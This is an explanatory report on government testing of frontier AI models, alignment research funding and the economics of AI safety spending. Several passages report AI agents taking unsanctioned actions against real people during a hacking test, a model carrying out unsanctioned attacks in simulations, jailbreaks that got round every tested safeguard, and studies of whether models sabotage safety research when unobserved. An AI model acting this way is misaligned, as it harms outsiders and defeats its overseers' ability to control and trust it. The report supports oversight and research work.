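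### How fast hacking ability has grown

AISI measures progress in hacking partly by the length of task a model can complete alone, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 2.8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9.

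Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks. The longest would take an expert only 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. AISI had limited how much computing the models could use on each task. Without that limit, the models would have succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a task length.

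The simulated networks were harder. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. These results show that both models can finish a long attack without help, but ten attempts each are too few to rank them, because two models with the same 45% chance of success would differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time.

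### Biology, self-copying and safeguards

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, still the latest edition, contains the widest set of results. It draws on tests of more than 30 models, and AISI normally ran each task ten times per model.

| Test | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with little experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
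| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |
| Tasks needed for a model to copy itself | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

The biology test had over 280 open-ended questions. The experts scored 38%, so a model that did 60% better than them scored about 61%. The questions were hard, and models still often got them wrong.

To test more directly whether a model could make a novice dangerous, AISI asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but odds and probabilities differ. If 20% of the internet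 group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with the model, or 2.7 times as high, which is still a large effect. AISI also found that novices who used a model more during laboratory work succeeded more often, though this may be because the keenest novices used it more.

The self-copying result, which sounds the most alarming, also needs the most qualification. It comes from 11 of the 20 tasks in AISI's test, all simplified. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep it running. AISI had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being asked.

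Safeguards improved, but unevenly. AISI's experts found a general way around the safeguards of every system they tested. For biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, the time they needed rose from ten minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. Ministers presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but other models and other kinds of request remained much easier to exploit. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI attributed the rest mainly to how much effort each company had made.

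### What developers changed after a test

The clearest cases come from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the two institutes. OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. It also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of these led to changes. Anthropic reported that one weakness the institutes found had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness.

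In all of these cases, the company that made the repair is also the one reporting it. Companies and institutes both benefit from reports of successful cooperation, and neither has published a full list of the flaws found and fixed. The system cards that credit AISI with finding flaws don't prove that the flaws were repaired. In DSIT's release, Narayan, the AI minister, said that testers and developers find weaknesses and fix them before models are widely used, but he gave no examples.

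Some fixes have probably never been made public. Until the end of 2025, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. If AISI reported a flaw privately and the developer fixed it before release, there might be no public record of the fix.

There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying a release because of a result from AISI or CAISI. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay the next stage of a new model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said no incident had prompted the delay.

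AISI has also had to repair its own systems. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents in two of its hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the institute's technical paper, which records 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts. None succeeded, and AISI knew of no harm. Most of the behaviour came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and its severity surprised the institute, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. On 1 October, AISI published an account of its security changes and acknowledged that work remained.

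### Results with no visible effect

CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders failed to decide what to do with them. The joint test of Kimi K3 took only days from launch to publication, but the institutes had no way to make Moonshot strengthen its safeguards before releasing the weights.

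Good access doesn't guarantee a timely public warning either. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September 2026. On 28 September, after customers had been using it for weeks, AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

A test can still help people other than the developer. AISI says the jumps it measured in April prompted international warnings about cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to strengthen their basic defences. In June the Five Eyes alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of highly sophisticated attacks could emerge within months, according to Anadolu's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*. AISI's tests were one source of that concern, though Anthropic had already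 raised the alarm by withholding Mythos from the public.

### From AISI's letter to the G20

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that help build their successors. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The letter became public the next day at Burnham's request.

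The directors were blunter about safety techniques. They said existing methods had significant limitations and there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They did not claim that the techniques would fail, but a ministry would not usually let heavier lorries cross a bridge without reliable evidence that it would hold them.

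AISI drew on three years of its own tests, but some of the most striking figures in the letter came from companies. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In the same summary, the average OpenAI researcher directed agents doing almost six eight-hour workdays' worth of work each day, up from about half a workday's worth at the start of the year. According to the letter, much of this evidence rested on the developers' own assessments, and shortages of computing power or data could slow progress.

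Anthropic counts a task toward the 26% figure if Claude can complete most of it from a general instruction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Completing a quarter of the tasks doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the progress, because the remaining tasks may hold everything else up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

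*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, found it unclear how much AI was speeding up AI research, because the leading laboratories do not report on it systematically. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is more suspicious. It discusses a METR study, commissioned by Anthropic, that attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Those are good reasons to want independent figures, and they support the directors' complaint that outsiders learn too late what companies' internal models can do.

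AISI's *Technical primer*, which accompanied the letter, says that faster research could outrun efforts to measure what models can do and to test protections against them. It adds that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, so a model may already have helped build the next one by the time it undergoes a pre-release test.

Burnham cited the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for the compact: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI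 must serve the public and stay out of criminals' hands. AISI is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia describes them as voluntary.

The letter gave Burnham a specific warning from his own government's experts, and he quoted its conclusion to Parliament, but there were other causes too. By September, heads of state had already issued a joint call for control of frontier AI, to which Brakel (2026) was responding in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*. The week before Burnham spoke, an attack that he said AI tools had enabled also disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions.

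So far this has led to a plan for negotiations. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and a G20 agreement without the United States would leave out the country where most frontier developers are based. The summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will have grown nearly sixfold by then. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* quotes Stuart Harvey, a software executive who wants Britain to make transparency a condition of operating in the country.

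### Whether tests give enough warning

One successful attack in a test is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but a failed one doesn't show that it is safe, because the tester may have used the wrong tools or the model may have held back. According to the Trends Report, AISI staff raised a model's score on hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points in two weeks by improving its tools and instructions. A criminal group with six months might raise it further.

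Critics of testing can also point to sudden jumps in model capabilities, which can quickly make results outdated. In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. About four months later, Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step attack. The first result was accurate when AISI published it, but a minister who had taken it as reassurance would have been badly misled.

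Defenders of testing reply that the trends already pointed in the right direction, and the numbers support this reasonably well. In mid-2025, models could complete hacking tasks of a little over an hour about half the time. The network attack "The Last Ones" takes an expert about 20 hours, which is 4.3 doublings longer. At eight months per doubling, models would have reached that length around the middle of 2028, and at 4.7 months, early in 2027. They reached it in April 2026. The comparison is rough, because AISI calculated the trend from short tasks and allowed far more computing power on the network attack. Even so, both forecasts were too slow by roughly one to two years.

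But a forecast that is too slow can still justify preparation, even if it is a poor guide to how long the preparation can take. A hospital that read the eight-month trend in late 2025 had reason to start repairing its systems at once, since large organisations take years to do it. METR separately found that ability in software engineering was doubling about every four months, which was another reason to prepare.

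Trends help testers predict models' hacking ability much more than their behaviour. Testers can plot hacking ability because it has grown over many successive models. AISI had no similar trend for agents attacking outsiders, and it did not anticipate how serious the July incident would be. Its hacking tests have also run out of tasks long enough to challenge the best models, so its next estimate of the trend in hacking ability will depend on how quickly it can build longer tasks.

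Testing has its own risks, including incidents like the one in July and false reassurance. A developer can advertise that a government institute examined its model even if the institute found serious problems or had only a few days to test it. On balance, the published results support the view that testing uncovers dangers sooner, but they are much weaker evidence that it has made anyone safer.

### What would show that testing lowers risk

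A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that testing works. If the risk of a disaster were 1% a year without testing and 0.5% with it, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would be about 90% without testing and 95% with it.

Repairs are easier to count, and an institute could publish, after a delay, how many serious flaws it reported, how many the developer fixed before release, and how long the fixes took. A second team could then attack the repaired model. If it needed 30 hours to break the safeguards and the first team had needed three, the repair made the model harder to break, though a determined attacker might still spend that long.

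It would also help to know which flaws the developer would have missed on its own. Suppose the developer's team finds 20 flaws in a model, AISI independently finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. AISI has found five that the developer missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total. The developer's team found two-thirds of the flaws AISI found (10 of 15), so it may have found two-thirds of all flaws. That would make 30 in total, of which the two teams have found 25. The estimate is probably too low, since both teams are likely to miss the flaws that are hardest to find.

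The access dispute of September 2026 created an accidental experiment of this kind, because AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models before release but not Mythos 5.1. Researchers could count the serious flaws found in each model after its release, but one untested model is far too few to settle anything, and Mythos 5.1's restricted release would hide some flaws. For a more informative experiment, AISI could draw lots to decide which of several similar products to test first, then compare those with the untested ones before testing the rest.

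Harm outside the laboratory is the hardest thing to measure. Stronger safeguards on closed models may push criminals towards open ones, which trail by only a few months, so a fall in attacks that use Claude or ChatGPT would not be enough to show that harm had fallen. Investigators would need to record which model an attacker used, whether a government had tested it, and whether the attacker had tried a better-protected model first.

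## How public money for alignment research is awarded and used

Testing can show that a model misbehaves, but finding ways to prevent it takes research, some of which governments fund. The main British scheme is the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI set up in July 2025 with other governments, charities and companies. It has backed about 60 projects, but the second round that AISI promised for summer 2026 did not open.

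### From call to contract

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million. In *Our priority research areas*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks applicants to work on one of two problems: how to prevent an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, and how to design a system that doesn't try. AISI split these into questions for particular disciplines, from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so that a mathematician or economist who had never worked on AI could find a problem in familiar terms. For example, two training runs with the same design can produce one model that memorises its examples and another that learns a general rule. AISI asks learning theorists which measurements distinguish such outcomes and which training conditions lead to each.

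The AI Security Institute said in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated. That is a sensible use of public money, since developers already pay for research that improves the models they sell.

Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply, subject to background checks. Grants normally ran from £50,000 to £1 million. Successful teams could also get cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, help from AISI's researchers and, if they had a product or service to sell, introductions to private investors. According to the launch announcement, quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), the computing was worth up to £5 million in total.

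The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited applicants' first form to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. Assessors judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, new and useful, and whether the team could carry it out. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to write a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert whose job was to help them improve it. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposal, and each funder could also score it by its own criteria.

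The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the numbers for the first round.

| Stage | Proposals | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | Over 800, from 42 countries | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | About 12.6% |
| Funded | 60 | About 7.5% |

The fund had £27 million by then, an average of £450,000 per project. If that total includes £5 million of computing, the average cash award is about £367,000. Other accounts differ slightly. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's home page, says "over" £27 million went to "over" 60 projects, and the fund's former managers call it a £30 million fund.

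Seven out of eight applicants were rejected on the basis of the 1,200-word form, while 59% of shortlisted teams received a grant. The published timetable allowed one week for shortlisting, from 10 to 17 September. Reading 800 forms at half an hour each would take 400 hours, or about 11 people working full time for that week. Half an hour is enough to reject a weak proposal, but it is very little time to judge an unfamiliar mathematical idea, which is the kind the fund was looking for.

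The AI Security Institute (AISI) requires recipients of its own grants to sign a standard agreement that it won't negotiate, according to its *How to apply*, though other funders may set different terms. Grantees report progress against agreed milestones, and AISI pays them monthly in arrears. At the end they submit a final report, which AISI checks against what they promised. An average grant spread over 18 months would come to £25,000 a month. A university can easily cover that amount until AISI reimburses it, but a three-person non-profit may not be able to, so AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

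AISI announced the awards, to projects in eight countries, on 20 February 2026 and said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. In March its website still listed a summer opening. By August AISI had written on the home page, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to offer other academic grants. The £120 million that the chancellor announced for AISI in October could pay for another round, but the government hasn't said that it will.

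### What the grantees are trying to show

One grant went to LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, for a system called Scientist AI. Its central part is a Predictor, which estimates how likely events are and has no goals of its own. For example, if an AI agent proposed to install a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the patch's likely effects before anyone let the agent install it.

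*AI Safety* (2026) describes two features meant to keep the Predictor honest. First, its training data records statements as claims made by their sources, not as facts. If a company states that its product is safe, the system learns that the company said so and treats the product's safety as a separate question. Second, training does not reward the Predictor for the effects of its forecasts. A forecaster rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to start a bank run by predicting one. AISI's grant covers the work on sources and two components that propose and check hypotheses in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. These are design requirements, and it remains open whether a system that met them would predict well enough to be useful.

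The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design to AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for instance, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, so the seller gets honest bids without having to trust the bidders. Bergemann and Morris are also studying what changes when a designer can make one party forget, which is possible with an AI but not with a human employee.

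In September 2026 they published a first paper with Andrew Koh, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026). One part models a designer who sets rules for an AI without knowing how capable it is or how far its aims differ from hers. If more capable AIs have aims closer to hers, under some simplifying assumptions the best rules serve her as well as the ones she would set if she knew both. But nobody knows whether more capable AIs are better aligned, so the proof is mainly useful for showing that researchers need to find this out.

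Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on learning theory. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers to reduce its errors, following a rule called an optimiser. Many different settings of those numbers give similarly low error, and with today's optimisers nobody can predict which one training will reach. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and try to use it to steer training towards better-aligned solutions. It will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves models, which would advance capabilities too.

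Two other Stanford projects study the causes of misalignment. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi will lead a study of what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. If people give the answers they think they should give, even an agent that learns perfectly from those answers will misjudge what they want.

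The fund has also paid for experiments. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) credits grants from the Alignment Project and from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder. Midtraining comes between the general training that teaches a model language and the final training that shapes its behaviour, and some developers now use it to teach a model how it should behave. It is hard to say what the public money achieved, since Coefficient Giving might have paid for the whole study. The researchers used AI, under supervision, to come up with ideas and run experiments, so the fund is already supporting partly automated research.

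### In-house teams and other public grants

AISI also does alignment research itself. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company to test whether they would sabotage safety research. The models did little better than chance when asked to tell the team's tests from real use, which makes it less likely that they behaved well only because they had recognized a test. The researchers warn, however, that a model might sabotage work only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. A university team would struggle to run such a study on unreleased models, because developers give AISI access that they don't give most academics. Grants are better for involving people AISI couldn't hire, such as tenured economists.

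AISI's smaller schemes cover a wider range of risks. Its Challenge Fund supports work on topics including misuse and safeguards, and an earlier programme backed 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. ARIA, the British agency for long-shot research, contributes to the Alignment Project and runs its own Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification (mathematically proving that software meets a specification) and on how organisations could use verification tools.

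Outside Britain, governments fund this field less directly. The Canadian and Australian institutes joined the Alignment Project as funders, and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR advertised the project's call for proposals. The AI Security Institute lists no American government agency or EU body among the project's backers. General science agencies in America and Europe can fund good proposals on AI safety, but the British-led fund is paying for this work at Stanford, Yale and MIT.

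### Resolution's $160 million

The Alignment Project opened with £15 million (about $20 million), which was large for its field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder in the area, had put about $12 million into technical alignment research the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

In July 2026 the private funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, promised $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had just founded with colleagues. That is about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's first round a year earlier and about twice AISI's planned annual budget. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant its largest for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant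 from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution may pass a small part of the money on to other researchers.

| Source of money | Total | Recipients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27m | 60 projects | £450,000 |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £5m | At least 25 projects | Up to £200,000 |
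| AI Safety Fund, one group of grants | Over $5m | 11 organisations | About $455,000 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | Up to $160m | 1 organisation | Up to $160m |

The AI Safety Fund in the table is industry-backed, and its figures come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Resolution began in June under the name Sequent. It combines people from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, with Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California. It doubts that AI companies' experiments on current models can give anyone confidence, before they train a superintelligent system, that the system will be safe. It will therefore back several approaches, some theoretical and some experimental. It accepts that all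 of them could fail, but hopes that even one or two successes would give better grounds for confidence.

Resolution also plans to have AI models do much of the research. People would choose the questions and definitions, and models would suggest conjectures, try to prove them, look for counterexamples and run small experiments. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that his team at AISI had bet on bringing more people into the field and that Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines".

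Theory suits automation because computers can often check proofs, and Resolution would also test the results with experiments. Suppose a model produces 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. A check that passes every good idea and a tenth of the bad ones leaves 10 good ideas and 99 bad ones. If a second check of the same quality has errors independent of the first's, it leaves 10 good ideas and about 10 bad ones, few enough for people to read. If it passes the same bad ideas as the first, it removes nothing.

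### Whether AI can do the research

At its launch, Resolution pointed to better coding agents and to AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Both are relevant, but their results are easy to check, because a program can run code and a mathematician can check a proof. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) comes closer to alignment research itself. It had automated researchers work on ten known alignment failures and compared them with 28 people who each had at least a year's experience in AI safety. The automated researchers could reduce failures of this kind, but benchmarks or automated audits could measure all ten, and the study didn't test whether the repairs would survive much further training.

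The best case for caution is in a paper from AISI itself, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. Bowkis and colleagues expect problems even if the AI isn't sabotaging the work. Some research tasks lack clear right answers and depend on judgements that people regularly get wrong, such as how far results from a small model apply to a large one. An AI trained on people's approval will learn to produce work that looks right to them, so the remaining errors will be the ones that reviewers are least likely to notice.

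Adding up the evidence is also hard because safety tests may share blind spots. If ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a blind spot that makes them all miss it, the chance is at least one in twenty. Tests designed by copies of one AI are especially likely to share blind spots. The plan also depends on each generation of AI assessing the next one correctly. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that ten in a row are correct is about 60%.

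Irving and Jacob Pfau wrote that paper with two colleagues in May and launched Resolution the next month. In its launch post, Resolution cites the concerns raised in the paper and concedes that automation may not work in time. It is going ahead because it thinks superintelligence could be only a few years away, and because checking ideas against both theory and experiments should screen out more false progress. Its approach looks better than automating experiments alone, but a machine can check only whether a theorem follows from its assumptions. People still have to judge whether those assumptions describe a real AI system, which is the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

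### Measuring progress

Public funders have difficulty judging whether alignment research works, because nobody can safely test whether a much more powerful system would do serious harm in the real world. Research on capabilities is easier to judge, since developers can train a model, measure it and try again. The Alignment Project's final reports will show whether teams delivered what they promised, but not whether the work made AI safer.

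A funder can look for intermediate results, such as developers adopting a training method, another team reproducing an experiment, or a proof ruling out an approach before anyone spends years on it. Irving points out that some of the most celebrated results in complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to compute, are proofs that certain methods can't work. He wants alignment researchers to value such obstacles as highly as successes. A government that counted only positive findings would give its grantees a reason to hide negative ones.

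AISI could also estimate how much its grants added by comparing the 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted teams that didn't get money. In two years, it could check what both groups had produced, concentrating on the proposals that the panel scored just above and just below the funding cutoff. If the rejected teams did the same work with other money, the grants added little. With so few teams the estimate would be rough, but the comparison would cost almost nothing.

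### Speed

The Alignment Project took 205 days from launch to announce its awards, although AISI had planned to decide within 16 weeks. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirm a grant. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will increase 2.7-fold in 205 days and more than thirtyfold over a two-year project. An experiment on the best model of early 2026 may therefore be out of date before the project's final report. Irving said in the UK government's press release when the fund opened that progress on alignment was not happening fast enough.

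Part of the delay comes from a more open and accountable process. Coefficient Giving was backing one team with well-known leaders, while AISI invited applications from around the world and had to be able to justify its choices to taxpayers. An open call also finds people whom a funder has never met. Delay does less harm to theoretical work than to experiments, because a theorem about incentives still holds when a new model comes out.

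Those arguments don't justify a gap of a year or more between rounds. AISI's Challenge Fund shows that a public body can work faster, since its published timetable allows roughly eight to ten weeks between application and decision. A standing call for proposals, with small, quick grants followed by larger ones for teams that produce useful work, would suit this field better than one big competition that may not be repeated.

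### Losing people

Irving says he left AISI because his partner wanted to be back in the United States, and he speaks warmly of working there. Even so, Resolution hired from the team that ran the government's alignment fund, and it pays well above the usual university and non-profit salaries. Resolution won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff, so those companies can still outbid everyone. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones, and judging a difficult proposal takes a senior researcher.

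AISI's plans for a second round disappeared between March and August, and the team's leaders left in June. Nobody has said that one caused the other, but a fund that relies on a handful of specialists is vulnerable when any of them leave. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be making the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, so others will have to train them.

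The loss to AISI isn't necessarily a loss to the public. Resolution intends to publish openly after checking for results that could be misused, and the researchers are still working on alignment outside the AI companies. They developed their approach at AISI, and a private donor then funded it on a larger scale than the government had attempted. Irving also argues that many safety researchers at AI companies would do more good in government, because the companies already have plenty of them. Grants let a professor at Yale work on alignment without giving up a chair or taking a civil service salary. But the government still needs people to select and supervise the grants, and paying a few senior specialists much more would cost little compared with a £27 million fund.

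### Money from the companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services support the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about 21% of the project's £27 million. OpenAI also depends on AISI's good opinion when the institute tests its models. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wants to support ideas pursued outside the leading laboratories.

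A company that contributes to the fund could influence the research without rejecting any proposals. It might favour work that improves its products over work that could show its methods are unsafe, and applicants might avoid subjects they expected a funder to dislike. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect how projects are chosen, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*. But the fund's rules allow every funder to score applications by its own criteria. Both can be true if OpenAI chose not to use that right, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing who scored which applications.

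Another possible conflict involves Bengio, who sits on the expert board that guides the fund's research focus and whose non-profit received one of the grants. The rules required the final panel to be independent of the research sponsors, but that did not make it independent of the advisers. There is no evidence that Bengio took part in the decision, and a fund that excluded everyone connected with its advisers would lose some of the best applicants in a small field. Research councils usually handle such conflicts by having the person leave the room and recording that they did.

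If the fund had refused OpenAI's £5.6 million, it could have supported about 12 fewer projects of average size. The money goes to researchers, so AISI doesn't need it to pay its own staff. The contribution hasn't silenced AISI, which published its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra seven months later, in September 2026. Private philanthropy can also depend on money from AI companies. Resolution stayed out of the AI companies partly so that it could speak out if alignment turned out to be very hard, yet it expects much of the next wave of donations to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who get rich when Anthropic sells shares.

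A better arrangement would keep companies' funding without giving them influence over how it is awarded. Companies could pay into a common pool with no right to score proposals, and AISI could publish each funder's contribution and every declared conflict of interest. A compulsory levy on large developers would go further, because no company could threaten to withdraw its share, but it would need legislation.

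## How much a government should spend: the cost-benefit calculation

A government could set its safety budget by estimating what a lower risk is worth to the people who face it, then spending as long as the next pound bought more than a pound's worth of safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) did this calculation for the risk that AI kills everyone. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. The basic reasoning is sound, but the largest figures appear to be about ten times too high, and the answer depends on two numbers that nobody has measured.

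### What a small risk of death is worth

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks, not on what they would accept to die. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same reasoning, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

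Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of people in the United States. Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. He claims only that a society will give up a lot to avoid a risk of this size, not that 4% was the right amount.

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment, Chevalier (2025) contrasts pandemic measures with efforts to prevent extinction. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But preventing extinction protects everyone, including those who paid nothing, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

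### Jones's formula

Jones imagines a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. After perhaps ten years, the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't. If it doesn't, people live out their lives.

Let *x* be spending on reducing the risk, *c* consumption, and δ(*x*) the risk that remains. One more dollar of spending costs people the enjoyment of one dollar of consumption, written *u*′(*c*). It also lowers the risk by −δ′(*x*), and what people stand to lose is *V*, the discounted value of the rest of their lives. The best level of spending is where the cost equals the benefit:

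*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × *V*

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing them by *u*′(*c*) × *c* leaves *x*/*c* on the left. If *s* is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, *x*/*c* is the same as *s*/(1 − *s*), so:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effect of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

The effect of spending is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. For the size of the risk, he uses 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a head each year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives:

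0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones considers all three numbers cautious. The formula also makes disagreements easy to trace, since someone who thinks the risk is half as large, or spending half as effective, will get a result half as large.

### The fuller model

The effect of spending should change as the budget grows, because the best projects get funded first. In the fuller model, the remaining risk is:

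δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^*G*]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the mitigable share, the part spending could remove. *G* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the mitigable risk that one year's GDP would remove. With the baseline values below, spending one year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%.

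| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Mitigable share (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Mitigable risk removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

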